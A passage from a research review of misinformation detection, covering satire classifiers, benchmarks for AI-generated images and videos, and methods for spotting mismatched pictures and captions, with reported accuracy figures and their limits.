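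If missing knowledge is the main problem, models with more knowledge should do better, and they clearly do at naming the target of a joke. The small models also scored slightly higher on The Onion than on the Australian site, perhaps because American news is more common in their training data, but the sites also differ in other ways.

Larger models did no better on the Romanian benchmark, which seems to contradict this. But without names or context, models can hardly use knowledge about a politician or a company. The benchmark mostly tests how models react to wording, so its results are weak evidence on whether knowledge would help with whole articles.

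Some failures happen even though the model probably has the knowledge it needs. One Betoota article presented Canada as a struggling underdog that had surprised everyone by winning its first gold medal at the Winter Olympics. A small model correctly named the skier and the event but treated Canada as a real underdog. Its training data very likely covered Canada's record in winter sports, but the model apparently failed to compare the claim with this information. Adding more facts would not be enough to fix that.

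Detectors may fail on satire for different reasons. Small classifiers trained on a few publishers seem more likely to fail because they have learned those publishers' style. For general-purpose models, the larger problems seem to be that they tend to treat any odd sentence as possible satire and fail to use relevant knowledge.

A more direct test would remove the joke but keep the satirical style. In the story about Gema, one could replace "as long as the videos have no sound" with the plausible "as long as YouTube pays a licence fee". A detector that relies on style should still label the article satire, while one that relies on plausibility should change its label. None of these studies tried this, although a few hundred pairs of original and edited articles would be enough to measure how often removing the joke changes each detector's label.

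## Tests of image detectors on pictures that have circulated

WildAIGC-Bench is a collection of pictures that had circulated online. Image detectors with high scores on older test sets did badly on it. For part of the collection, Yu and colleagues gathered 20 edited pictures with their originals and ran 24 systems on both versions. For 17 of the 20 pairs, most of the systems accepted both the edit and the original. Detectors' performance depends largely on what they look for and on what happens to a picture when people share it. Nobody has yet built similar pairs for satire, with versions of the same article with and without the joke.

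### What image detectors look for

Many detectors look for traces that a generator leaves in all its pictures. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity Prevails*, describe how these methods developed. Early generators enlarged a small grid of numbers step by step into a full picture, which left faint checkerboard patterns. These often show up more clearly when the picture is separated into its frequencies, the wave-like patterns that add up to the image. They range from broad ones, such as the gradient of a sky, to fine ones, such as grain. A camera sensor adds random noise at the fine end, where a generator may leave a more regular pattern.

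Most current generators work on a compressed version of the picture and use a decoder to turn it into pixels. The decoder is half of an autoencoder, a program that compresses a picture and rebuilds it. A generated picture has already been through the decoder, so compressing and rebuilding it again changes it very little, while a photograph changes more. Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, turned this difference into a score. For a picture *v* and its rebuilt copy *R*(*v*), it is

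*s*(*v*) = −log(1 − cos(*φ*(*v*), *φ*(*R*(*v*)))).

Here *φ* is the list of numbers that an image encoder produces, and cos is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The score is higher when the picture changes less.

Pandey set the threshold so that the score flagged 5% of genuine photographs. The score then caught 94% to 100% of the pictures from four versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion when Pandey used the exact decoder that had produced them. It caught only 7% to 42% with a nearly identical version of that decoder. For one of the four generators, Pandey found the right decoder only after the planned test had failed. An investigator who doesn't know where a picture came from would have the same difficulty finding the right decoder.

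Detectors can also compare parts of a picture with each other. A pasted-in face may differ from its surroundings in noise, sharpness, lighting or compression. The editing detector for satirical pictures tried to use differences in compression. But Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) found in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* that detectors often react to a trace the editing tool leaves across the whole picture rather than to the edited part.

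Zhou and colleagues tested a newer approach that doesn't require anyone to specify the traces. They took large image encoders trained on recent web data, left them unchanged and trained a simple classifier on top. The best one averaged 94.0% balanced accuracy on four collections of web pictures, compared with 85.0% for the best specialised detector. They suspect that the encoders had learned the look of generated pictures because the web now contains so many of them. These classifiers still did poorly on small edits.

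### What sharing does to the traces

Platforms compress pictures to save space, usually as JPEGs. JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds off the finest patterns in each block, where many generator traces are. Some traces partly survive. In *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), an unusual rise at the finest frequencies remained visible even at JPEG quality 60 on a scale of 100. But a trace visible in a graph may still be too weak for a detector. Shrinking a picture once and then saving it as a JPEG, or blurring it slightly, lowered recall by 19 to 27 points for the detectors that Pandey had trained on autoencoder traces.

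A screenshot rescales and recompresses the picture and often adds text and buttons around it. Photographing a screen changes more, because the camera records a new picture with its own noise. For *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) sent 10,000 generated and 10,000 genuine pictures through messaging and social media platforms two to six times. They also made copies by scanning a print or photographing a print, a screen or a projection. The table shows recall for four of the 17 detectors after further training on part of the same dataset.

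| Detector | Original files | After sharing | After scanning or photographing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT | 93.5% | 92.8% | 64.3% |
| DIRE | 89.7% | 90.3% | 1.4% |
| DNF | 90.6% | 91.0% | under 0.1% |
| AIDE | 79.0% | 74.7% | 76.0% |

These four still performed well on shared images, but recall for another detector, SAFE, fell by 97 points. DIRE classified almost every scanned or photographed copy as genuine, including copies of generated pictures. A detector that withstands one kind of processing can evidently fail completely on another, so a test with a single JPEG setting is weak evidence of robustness.

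Small edits are also hard to detect, because most of the edited photograph is still genuine. Like MM-FusionNet, image detectors tend to shrink or crop pictures before analysing them. If somebody adds a logo 100 pixels wide to a photograph 2,000 pixels wide, and the detector shrinks it to 518, the logo is then only about 26 pixels wide. Any trace of editing in the logo has to outweigh a large genuine background.

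### A benchmark that image width could solve

Some older test sets also contain shortcuts that don't work on circulated pictures. Chameleon, a set of 14,863 genuine and 11,170 generated pictures from the web, was meant to be especially realistic. Pandey found that every genuine picture in it is exactly 500 pixels wide, while only one generated picture is. A detector that checks only the width can therefore catch 99.99% of the fakes with no false alarms.

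To measure how much detectors had benefited from differences in image dimensions, Pandey gave the generated pictures the dimensions of genuine ones and resaved them as JPEGs. Recall for one detector, SimLBR, fell from 84.0% to 75.8%. Because this also put every fake through another round of processing, Pandey made a control set with the same processing but without the matched dimensions. Across the detectors, the extra processing lowered recall by 5 to 11 points, and matching the dimensions lowered it by at most 4.

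The shortcut therefore inflated these scores only slightly. The detectors in Pandey's test crop or resize every picture to a fixed square, which hides most of the information about its original width. A detector that used the file's dimensions could have scored almost 100% without learning anything about generated pictures.

Compression can also reveal the label. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) examined one test set in which all the genuine pictures shared one JPEG setting and all the generated ones shared another, so a program could have separated them from the file headers alone. Detectors that did well on this set failed on screenshots, which no longer have that difference. They may have relied on compression or been unable to handle a new kind of picture, and the test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

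A similar mismatch in the GenImage benchmark even made one detection method appear to improve when pictures were compressed. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) found that about half of the improvement disappeared once all the files had the same format.

### Six hundred circulated fakes

To build WildAIGC-Bench, Yu and colleagues looked for pictures through news events and fact-checks instead of collecting the output of known generators. Language models searched for candidates, and human reviewers accepted a picture as fake only if they had evidence about that particular picture, such as the original photograph, an admission by its creator or a published investigation. The set contains 600 generated or edited pictures and 638 photographs of related subjects. The researchers did not use image detectors to select the pictures. Doing so could have favoured fakes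 that are easy to detect.

"Fake" in this benchmark means that AI generated or altered the picture, even if nobody meant to deceive. The fakes include an openly labelled campaign by the clothing company Mango and a frame of real footage that AI had sharpened, adding facial details that were not in the original. 23 of the 24 systems classified the sharpened frame as real.

The systems fall into three groups. The "forensic specialists" in the table are vision-language models with extra training in recognising fakes. All figures are averages for pictures without the surrounding post.

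| Group | Recall | False alarms | Balanced accuracy | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 image detectors | 27.6% | 11.6% | 58.0% | B-Free, 66.6% |
| 6 forensic specialists | 38.7% | 17.8% | 60.4% | UniGenDet, 67.7% |
| 8 general vision-language models | 51.9% | 5.6% | 73.1% | Gemini-3.8-Flash, 79.2% |

PE-518, an image detector that Yu and colleagues trained themselves, averaged 95.0% on eight older benchmarks and 60.6% here, where it detected only 23% of the fakes. Its training data included part of one of the eight benchmarks, WildRF, but the average without WildRF is still 94.4%. Moving the threshold would not have helped much, because the fakes hardly scored higher than the photographs (AUROC fell from 98.6% to 56.6%).

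PE-518 uses the same kind of encoder as one of the classifiers that Zhou and colleagues found very successful on web pictures, so a modern encoder is evidently not enough. DRCT and AIDE, which had performed well on repeatedly shared pictures after further training, scored 57.8% and 54.5%.

The new set differs from the older ones in its newer generators, small edits and processing, so it is unclear how much each contributes to the drop. Its pictures may also be harder to detect than the average fake online, since fact-checkers tend to write about pictures that have fooled people. One fact-checking site, Lead Stories, supplied 131 of the 600 pictures.

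Part of the general models' lead probably comes from knowledge about the world. One fake showed the Hollywood sign burning during the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. Kimi-K3 labeled it fake and mentioned that the real sign had not burned, while GPT-5.6-sol labeled it real because the firelight and terrain looked right. Some models' training data may have included the picture or a fact-check of it. But Yu and colleagues kept reasoning off or low for all eight models and did not test the strongest models of late 2026, so 79.2% is not an upper limit for this kind of system.

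The groups also miss partly different pictures. All ten image detectors missed the same 94 fakes, but Gemini caught 45 of them. B-Free caught 79 of the 240 fakes that Gemini missed. Flagging every picture that either Gemini or B-Free flags would catch 439 of the 600 fakes (73%), with at most 30 false alarms among the 638 photographs. The balanced accuracy would be at least 84%, higher than that of any single system.

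This pair looks good partly because it was chosen after the results were known. Of the 80 possible pairs of an image detector and a general model, only 35 did better than the general model alone, because pairing also combines the two systems' false alarms. Ninety-six of the fakes, or 16%, got past at least three quarters of the systems in every group.

### Edits next to their originals

The 20 edited pictures with known originals are the strictest test in the benchmark, because the subject, the setting and most of the pixels are the same in both versions. A system solves a pair only if it flags the edited picture and accepts the original. In one case, somebody removed two parked vehicles from a photograph of a shopfront and submitted the result as proof that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 systems solved that pair. Of the 20 pairs, Gemini solved eight, Kimi-K3 seven, GPT-5.6-sol one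 and PE-518 none.

A detector could score an edited picture higher than the original and still give both the same verdict, if both scores fall on the same side of the threshold. Yu and colleagues therefore checked which version got the higher score. The best three of the ten image detectors each scored the edited version higher in 14 of the 20 pairs. Tossing a coin for each pair would do at least that well about one time in 17. With ten detectors and so few pairs, this is weak evidence that any of them detected the edits.

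### What cropping removes

Of the 600 fakes, 126 had something around the picture, such as a caption, an account name or a watermark. Yu and colleagues tested every system on both the full file and the cropped picture, then grouped the results by what the crop had removed. The table shows the average change in recall, in percentage points.

| Removed by cropping | Pictures | General models | Image detectors |
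|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark or AI label | 25 | −23.0 | +3.6 |
| Text of the claim | 44 | −10.8 | +5.2 |
| Both | 12 | −44.8 | +5.8 |
| Neither | 35 | +1.1 | +4.6 |
| Unclear | 10 | −6.3 | +8.0 |
| All | 126 | −12.8 | +5.0 |

The image detectors improved slightly in every row after cropping, perhaps because the picture filled more of the input. The general models lost recall only when the crop removed a watermark or the text of the claim, so they had evidently relied on these. On the pictures that lost a watermark or text, GPT-5.6-sol's recall fell from 61.9% to 34.1%. It rejected one post about a train because of the watermark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, then accepted the same picture without the watermark as plausible news footage.

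The exact sizes of the drops are uncertain because the group with the largest drop has only 12 pictures. Yu and colleagues also used the cues already in the posts instead of assigning them at random, so the groups may differ in other ways.

In a second example, a caption placed two celebrating cricketers at the 2026 final, which led GPT-5.6-sol to question whether the players had appeared there together. Using a caption or watermark makes sense for judging a post, but a model that succeeds this way has not necessarily found anything wrong with the picture. It may accept the same picture when someone reposts it without the text.

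### Pictures with Community Notes

CONVEX, the collection behind *The Synthetic Media Shift*, is much larger and allows a comparison over time. It contains 66,135 picture posts from X, each paired with a Community Note. Of the pictures, 60.2% were miscaptioned, 23.3% edited and 16.3% AI-generated. Image detectors cannot help with the miscaptioned pictures, the largest group, just as they could not help with the flood photograph.

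A post with two notes counts twice in these shares, but all three categories average between 1.8 and 1.9 notes per post, so counting each post once would change the shares by only about one percentage point. The shares describe misinformation that users noticed and chose to write about, which may differ from what circulates unnoticed.

The labels were assigned automatically. A keyword search of the note and Gemma 3, a vision-language model that received the post, the picture and the note, each produced a category. If the two disagreed, Gemma 3 was run again with the keyword result as a hint, and the majority result became the label. In a manual check of 100 picture posts per category, the labels were right for 91% of the AI-generated pictures, 95% of the edited ones and 92% of the miscaptioned ones.

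These percentages may overstate how often the labels are correct, because the notes can be wrong. Only about 30% of the posts had a note on which enough users agreed for X to rate it helpful or unhelpful. It is unclear whether the manual check went beyond what the notes claimed.

The researchers tested the detectors on 10,866 AI-generated pictures from 2023 to 2025 and an equal number of miscaptioned ones, which served as the genuine class. The table shows how recall changed between the first half of 2023 and the second half of 2025, and the false alarm rate over the whole period.

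| System | Recall, early 2023 | Recall, late 2025 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| RINE (image detector) | 74.7% | 39.3% | 30.5% |
| B-Free (image detector) | 70.7% | 41.7% | 27.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.2% | 62.2% | 31.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 61.1% | 45.7% | 21.2% |

False alarms stayed roughly level. By late 2025, RINE flagged about 39% of the AI-generated pictures and about 31% of the genuine ones. The most likely reason for the fall is that generators improved while the detectors stayed the same. The vision-language models' training data may also have included some of the older fakes. Labelling errors could explain part of the fall only if they had become more common, which the manual check can't show because it gives no separate figures for each year. Gemma 3's results deserve extra caution because the model helped choose the labels it was then tested on.

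Both benchmarks included B-Free, with equivalent thresholds. It flagged 3.1% of the genuine photographs in WildAIGC-Bench and 27.8% of those in CONVEX. Wrong labels might explain several percentage points of the difference, but hardly all of it, and the sources of the photographs are a more likely explanation. Five news websites supplied 565 of the 638 genuine photographs in WildAIGC-Bench, whereas those in CONVEX had been posted on X, often after several rounds of saving and compression. A detector with a low false alarm rate on press photographs may therefore have a higher one on pictures from social media.

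### False alarms when fakes are rare

Even a detector with a low false alarm rate can flag more genuine pictures than fakes if most pictures are genuine. On WildAIGC-Bench, Gemini-3.8-Flash had a recall of 60% and a false alarm rate of 1.57%. If a detector with those rates checked 10,000 pictures, 100 of them fake, it would catch 60 fakes and miss 40. It would also flag about 155 of the 9,900 genuine pictures. Only 60 of the roughly 215 flagged pictures would be fake, a precision of 28%.

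In general, with recall *r*, false alarm rate *f* and a share *q* of fakes among all pictures,

precision = *rq* / (*rq* + *f*(1 − *q*)).

| Fakes among 10,000 pictures | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 60 | 155 | 28% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 600 | 141 | 81% |
| 5,000 (50%) | 3,000 | 79 | 97% |

In most benchmarks, about half the images are fake, as in the bottom row, but a platform that scans everything its users post is probably closer to the top row.

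The 1.57% figure comes from 10 false alarms among 638 photographs. Its 95% Wilson interval is about 0.9% to 2.9%, so the example could produce about 85 to 280 false alarms. At GPT-5-mini's rates on CONVEX (55.0% recall and a 15.1% false alarm rate), the platform would catch 55 fakes and wrongly flag about 1,490 genuine pictures.

A detector with a precision of 28% can still be useful if people check its verdicts. They would look at the 215 flagged pictures instead of all 10,000 and would find 60 of the 100 fakes. Labelling or removing all 215 automatically would harm more honest users than dishonest ones.

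### Video

Most misleading videos are genuine footage with a false description. Among the 86,131 pairs of video posts and notes in CONVEX, 75.6% were miscaptioned, 12.8% AI-generated and 9.3% edited. Detectors seem to perform much the same on generated and edited videos as on pictures, and worse in several tests.

For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video and 1,975 pictures that people had flagged as suspicious on social media or submitted to TrueMedia.org, a free detection site. Three open-source video detectors had an AUROC between 87% and 96% on the datasets from their original publications, but only 50% to 63% on these videos. The best commercial tool classified 78% of the videos and 82% of the pictures correctly. Users often submitted material because they couldn't tell whether it was real, so these videos are probably harder to classify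 than average.

Chandra and colleagues also compared accuracy with and without each trait to see which ones went with mistakes, which the error review by He and colleagues did not do. The open-source detectors were 31 points less accurate on videos in which only some of the faces were fake, and 17 points less accurate where something other than a face was changed. Training on 60% of the collection raised the best detector's accuracy to 75%, but the gap for changes outside the face was even larger, at 35 points.

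Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested detectors on political deepfakes from social media, using 232 pictures and 173 videos. Hive Moderation, a commercial tool, missed 18.5% of the fake pictures and 66% of the fake videos. Lin and colleagues describe the 66% as a tendency to flag genuine videos, but their published rates imply that Hive missed 93 of the 141 fake videos and flagged only 3 of the 32 genuine ones. GPT-5 also did worse on videos, with an AUROC of 85.3% compared with 96.6% on pictures. All three commercial tools that accepted videos were less accurate on them than always answering "fake", which would have scored 81.5%.

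Results on that test were much better than on WildAIGC-Bench. Reality Defender, another commercial tool, classified 93.5% of the pictures correctly, while always answering "fake" would have scored 86.2%. But most of the fakes dated from 2023 and 2024, and Lin and colleagues ran the commercial tools in September 2025, when their makers had had time to adapt. The test also included only about 32 genuine pictures, too few to measure false alarms well.

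The best evidence on the newest video generators comes from clips that researchers made themselves. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven recent generators to make 2,420 clips of a single person speaking and compared them with 271 real ones. Nine detectors, all trained on an older collection of manipulated faces, had an AUROC between 44% and 70% on this test, compared with 76% to 94% on another set of face manipulations. The clips had never circulated, so repeated sharing cannot explain the drop. People who watched the clips without sound correctly identified 52.6% of the generated ones and 76.0% of the real ones.

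## Experiments on text and image that do not belong together

An image detector cannot help when a genuine photograph has a false caption, as in about 60% of the picture posts with Community Notes on X. To catch such a post, a detector has to compare the picture with the text, usually by measuring how similar they are. This works fairly well when somebody has paired a caption with a picture from another story, but badly on posts like the one about the flood.

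### How a model scores a match

Most of these detectors build on CLIP, the model that also supplied MM-FusionNet's image encoder. CLIP has one encoder for pictures and one for text. Its developers trained both on 400 million picture-text pairs from the web, so that a picture and its own text produce lists of numbers, or vectors, that point in similar directions. The match score is the cosine of the angle between the picture's vector *v* and the text's vector *t*:

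cos(*v*, *t*) = (*v* · *t*) / (|*v*| |*t*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies their lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose each vector had only three numbers, one for storms and water, one for streets, and one for sport. The caption "Storm Ada, 12 August: our high street today" might become (3, 4, 0), which has length 5.

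| Picture | Vector | Cosine with the caption |
|---|---|---|
| The high street under water six years ago | (4, 3, 0) | 0.96 |
| The same street under water this morning | (4.1, 2.9, 0) | 0.95 |
| Children playing football in a street | (0, 3, 4) | 0.48 |

For the old flood, the products add up to 12 + 12 + 0 = 24, and dividing by 5 × 5 gives 0.96. Real CLIP vectors have 512 or 768 numbers, none with such a clear meaning. Real scores are also much lower, typically about 0.3 for a genuine news picture and its own caption.

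The old flood scores as well as a new one would because both pictures show what the caption mentions and neither shows the year.

An object can raise the score even when it is not in the picture. *ORIC* (2025), a test of object recognition, used CLIP to find objects that were absent from a picture but fit the scene. Vision-language models had more trouble recognising that these objects were missing.

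### Visible contradictions and invisible ones

Some captions contradict their pictures. *NewsCLIPpings* (Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach, 2021) describes a caption about marches above a photograph of two people with no crowd. The paper's detector accepted the pair, but a careful reader could have spotted the problem.

Other false captions don't contradict anything visible in the picture. One photograph of festival grounds covered in rubbish circulated with the claim that it dated from June 2022, after a speech by the climate activist Greta Thunberg. It was taken in 2015, which closer inspection of the pixels would not reveal. *VERITE* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2023) uses it as an example of a picture and caption that mislead together.

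A visible mismatch between text and image does not prove that a post is fake. Luo and colleagues point out that genuine news captions often mention people who are not in the picture. A detector that flagged every such caption would therefore raise many false alarms.

### Swapping news pictures automatically

Researchers need thousands of mismatched pairs to train a detector, and fact-checkers have not collected that many. Researchers first gave captions random pictures from other stories, but these mismatches are too easy to detect. When Luo and colleagues had CLIP choose between a caption's own news picture and four random ones, it chose correctly 97% of the time.

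For the NewsCLIPpings dataset, they looked for more convincing swaps among news pictures from the Guardian, the BBC, USA Today and the Washington Post. They used four methods:

- Take the picture with the highest CLIP score for the caption.
- Find the most similar caption from another story and take its picture.
- Take a picture of a person the caption names, but in a different context.
- Take a picture of the same type of scene from a different event.

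The two stories had to be at least 30 days apart. Except in the third method, their captions could not name any of the same people, places or organisations. Every caption appears twice, once with its own picture and once with a swapped one, so a detector given only the text can do no better than chance.

After a final filter, half of the swapped pictures scored at least as high with CLIP as the originals. The version of CLIP used in the filter would therefore pick the right picture only half the time.

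| Judge | Genuine pairs accepted | Swapped pairs caught | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, trained on an even mix of the four methods | 70.1% | 50.4% | 60.2% |
| CLIP, trained on all the swaps | 75.7% | 56.5% | 66.1% |
| People, on 200 of the pairs | 96.2% | 35.0% | 65.6% |

People and the better CLIP model did about equally well overall, but people missed more swaps and raised far fewer false alarms. The wording of the question may explain part of this, because Luo and colleagues asked whether the image *could* belong to the caption, and for a well-chosen swap the sensible answer is often yes. They also told people not to use a search engine.

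For 31 of the 100 swapped pairs, all five people who judged the pair were wrong. Luo and colleagues estimate that someone who recognised the people shown or knew more of the context could solve about two thirds of these. The rest may be impossible to solve from the post alone.

### Making both inputs necessary

Swapping pictures leaves the captions true, whereas the flood post has a caption that is false about its own picture. Papadopoulos and colleagues included both kinds in VERITE, a test set of 1,000 pairs based on fact-checks from Snopes and Reuters. One of the fact-checks concerned a collapsed railway bridge:

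| Class | Picture | Caption places the collapse in |
|---|---|---|
| True (338 pairs) | The Russian bridge | Murmansk, June 2020 |
| Miscaptioned (338) | The Russian bridge | The war in Ukraine, 2022 |
| Swapped (324) | A collapsed bridge in Chile | Murmansk, June 2020 |

The picture of the Russian bridge appears with both a true caption and a false one, and the true caption appears with both the right picture and a wrong one. Papadopoulos and colleagues call this modality balancing. They also deleted giveaway words such as "allegedly" and gave true and false captions the same sentence structure.

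A program that recognised every false caption and called everything else true would get 67.6% right from the text alone. In practice, the best text-only classifier scored 43.7%, the best picture-only classifier 37.5%, and the best classifier with both inputs 52.1%. Always answering "true" would have scored 33.8%.

The balancing matters most for miscaptioned images. When Papadopoulos and colleagues left out the swapped pairs, the true captions no longer appeared twice. A classifier that received only the captions then scored best on the remaining pairs, at 64.8%. Adding the images lowered the score to between 58.4% and 64.5%, depending on how the classifier combined the inputs.

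Two older test sets had the same problem on a larger scale. On COSMOS, which also draws its false pairs from Snopes, a text-only classifier scored 72.6%, while versions that also used the pictures scored 62% to 67%. Papadopoulos and colleagues examined 200 of the COSMOS pairs and found that 41% combined a false claim with a picture only loosely related to it, so the claim was false whatever the picture showed.

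On VMU-Twitter, a collection of tweets with pictures, the bias was toward pictures rather than text. A picture-only classifier scored 83.7%, and adding the tweets' text lowered this to about 80%. The training set has only 410 pictures for some 17,000 tweets, and many of the pictures are edited, so a classifier can learn to ignore the text. In one example, the classifier gave a picture the same label with its own tweet and with two unrelated ones.

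### Similarity without fact-checking

Researchers still use NewsCLIPpings and VERITE, for example in *TRUST-VL* (2025), which presents a detector that explains its verdicts. By 2024, scores on NewsCLIPpings had passed 90%. In *Similarity over Factuality*, Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2024) asked how much of this progress came from checking facts.

A small classifier trained on a single number per pair, the cosine similarity between picture and caption, scored 80.7% on NewsCLIPpings, even though the dataset's filter was meant to make such scores useless. The filter probably failed because it had balanced the scores of one version of CLIP, while the classifier used a larger version.

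They then added the most similar picture and text from a web search and calculated the cosine between each pair of the four items. With these six numbers, the classifier reached 90.0%, compared with 88.4% for Sniffer, a far more complex detector. A version of the simple classifier still performed well with only 710 training examples, so the pattern it learned cannot be very complicated.

Their most elaborate model, AITR, combined the six cosines with the full vectors and scored 93.3%. Its results on VERITE show what the method leaves out:

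| Class in VERITE | Median cosine of picture and caption | AITR's correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0.31 | 92.3% |
| Swapped | 0.24 | 69.2% |
| Miscaptioned | 0.29 | 13.0% |

AITR flagged 13.0% of the miscaptioned images as false, but it also flagged 7.7% of the true pairs, so it did barely better than flagging pairs at random. The miscaptioned pairs have cosine similarities almost as high as those of true pairs, as in the flood example.

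The web evidence was misleading in these cases. The typical false caption resembled the retrieved text more closely (0.46) than the typical true caption did (0.32), perhaps because other websites had repeated the false claim. AITR had learned from NewsCLIPpings to treat a close resemblance as a sign of truth.

AITR's training data contained no miscaptioned images, which makes the test hard. But training on such images doesn't solve the problem either. The best classifier in the 2023 study was trained on artificial examples, and it correctly classified only 33.4% of the miscaptioned images and 70.7% of the true pairs.

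### Comparing word by word

A single cosine similarity score for the whole post can hide one false detail in an otherwise accurate caption. *UNMATCH* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2026) therefore finds the best-matching patch of the picture for each word and the best-matching word for each patch. It then summarises both sets of scores, including how low the lowest quarter is. If a caption described a street, a flood and an elephant, but the picture showed no elephant, the average match might still be good, but the low score for "elephant" would stand out.

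The attention step in a fusion model normally gives more weight to the parts of a picture that match the text. In *Multimodal Inverse Attention Network with Intrinsic Discriminant Feature Exploitation*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) add a second step that reverses the weights, so that the parts that do not match count more.

Li and colleagues tested UNMATCH on 838 claims with pictures from Snopes, 197 of them true. Without outside evidence, it reached a balanced accuracy of 71.1%, compared with 60.3% for a text-only classifier. A version that used only the vectors for the whole picture and the whole claim scored 69.3%, so the word-by-word comparison added less than two points. With so few true claims, the margin of error is about 3.6 points, so this gain could be due to chance.

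The test set also mixes doctored pictures with genuine ones in a false context, and Li and colleagues don't report results for the two kinds separately. It is therefore unclear whether the program found more false details or was better at something else.

Shuffling the pictures among the true claims raised the average estimated probability of a false pair from 39% to 61%. This indicates that the program uses the relation between picture and text, because a classifier that ignored either one would have shown no such rise. But a shuffled picture usually shows something quite different from what the claim describes, so the test provides little evidence about whether the program can detect wrong dates or places.

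### When the captions give the answer away

A benchmark can be solvable from the text alone even when its pictures give no clue to the answer. For *NEPOOC-M*, Khatiwada (2026) collected 545 pictures from Nepali misinformation, most of them from fact-checking organisations. Each picture appears once with a true caption and once with a false one, so a picture-only detector can do no better than chance.

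The captions are not balanced in this way. A text-only model reached an F1-score of 94.65%, averaged over true and false pairs, and the best fusion model reached 94.56%. A much simpler classifier that used only stylistic features, such as length and final punctuation, scored 92.5%. When Khatiwada removed the punctuation, the two neural models' scores fell by about 21 points.

The cause is how the captions were collected. For 469 of the 545 pictures, Khatiwada copied both captions word for word from a fact-check, and fact-checkers evidently punctuate a claim differently from their own explanation. Phrases such as "claim is false" also remained in 30% of the true captions and 16% of the false ones. In 27 pairs, the true and false captions differ only in punctuation and spacing.

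Khatiwada discloses all of this and recommends testing every new benchmark with a classifier that uses only caption style. The 94% is therefore weak evidence that a detector could recognise a false caption on social media, where nobody has written a matching true one.

### Which input decides, post by post

A benchmark may contain some posts that can be judged true or false from the text alone, some from the picture alone and some only from both together. In *Unveiling Modality Bias*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to sort posts into these groups automatically. A headline about Adolf Hitler coming back to life, for instance, belongs in the first group because it is false with any picture.

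Their first method compares three detectors, one with only the picture, one with only the text and one with both. Let *V* be the number of inputs a detector received if its verdict is right, and 0 if it is wrong. The contributions of the two inputs are then

picture: ½ [*V*(picture) + *V*(both) − *V*(text)]

text: ½ [*V*(text) + *V*(both) − *V*(picture)]

This is the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint gain fairly among players. The input that contributes more counts as decisive, and if both contribute equally, the post counts as balanced.

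Subtracting one line from the other cancels the term for the detector with both inputs and leaves *V*(picture) − *V*(text). A post therefore counts as balanced whenever the two single-input detectors are both right or both wrong. For such a post, either input may have been enough, both may have been necessary, or all three detectors may have failed. A benchmark for text-image contradictions needs only the posts for which both inputs were necessary.

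The second method measures how strongly the picture and the text each influence a vision-language model's output through its last attention layer. The third blanks out parts of the post, such as the main object or the key words, and estimates how much each part directly affects the verdict. A vote among the three methods determines the final label.

Lin and colleagues compared the labels with human judgments on 300 posts from Fakeddit and MMFakeBench. A vote among the methods was more reliable than a single method, but the results depended on which detectors were used. The methods also agreed more often on balanced posts than on posts where either the text or the image decides the result. The labels are probably good enough for a first sorting of a large dataset, but a person would have to check them before anyone reported error rates by type.

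### Models that believe the text

A vision-language model can rely too heavily on text even when the picture clearly contradicts it. Zhang, Ding and colleagues tested this in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) with ConText-VQA, a set of 920 multiple-choice questions about everyday pictures. They kept only questions that all 11 models in the study had answered correctly.

The models then received a message arguing for a wrong answer, for example that the highest bird in a picture was sitting when it was in flight. The message came in four versions: plain repetition, a seemingly logical argument about details in the picture, a claim of expertise and an emotional description. The table gives the share of questions that five of the models still answered correctly after one message.

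| Model | Average | Repetition | Logic | Expertise | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.3% | 16.9% | 14.0% | 16.7% | 17.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 27.4% | 59.3% | 10.5% | 16.6% | 23.3% |
| Qwen-VL-2.5-7B | 64.4% | 81.8% | 42.6% | 59.1% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9% | 26.4% | 79.6% | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 84.6% | 62.3% | 90.7% | 93.8% | 91.6% |

Average accuracy across all 11 models fell by 48.2%. Every model started at 100%, so this is both the relative loss and the loss in percentage points. This figure would not apply to questions that the models sometimes get wrong anyway.

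Plain repetition misled GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Pro more often than any other kind of message. The models may have treated a flat statement as a correction from the user, whereas they could check an argument about visible details against the picture. Gemini-2.5-Pro also wrote the misleading messages, which may have made them less effective against it.

The models date from 2024 and 2025, and Zhang and colleagues switched off their reasoning modes, so newer models may well resist false text better. The set-up also differs from judging a news post, because the false text came from the user, whom a model has some reason to trust, while a detector is prompted to judge the caption.

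Still, the experiment suggests how a detector might miss a visible contradiction. If it first treats the flood's August date as true, it may interpret the bare trees as dead or diseased. The attention measurements in *Seeing Is Not Checking* suggest that a detector can make this mistake without ignoring the picture.

A model that compares picture and text poorly, as GPT-5-mini does on MMFakeBench, would make similar mistakes. A reviewer can separate the two explanations by asking the model about the picture before showing it the caption. If the model mentions bare trees and then accepts the caption's August date, it detected the evidence but failed to use it.

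### Accurate parts that mislead together

A post can mislead even if the picture is genuine, the headline is accurate and the two belong together. In *What's Left Unsaid?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied news previews, which are the picture and headline that people see on social media before they open an article. One preview gives the impression of a coordinated crackdown on illegal actors, but the full article is mainly about public concern that the operations were too aggressive and affected ordinary immigrants.

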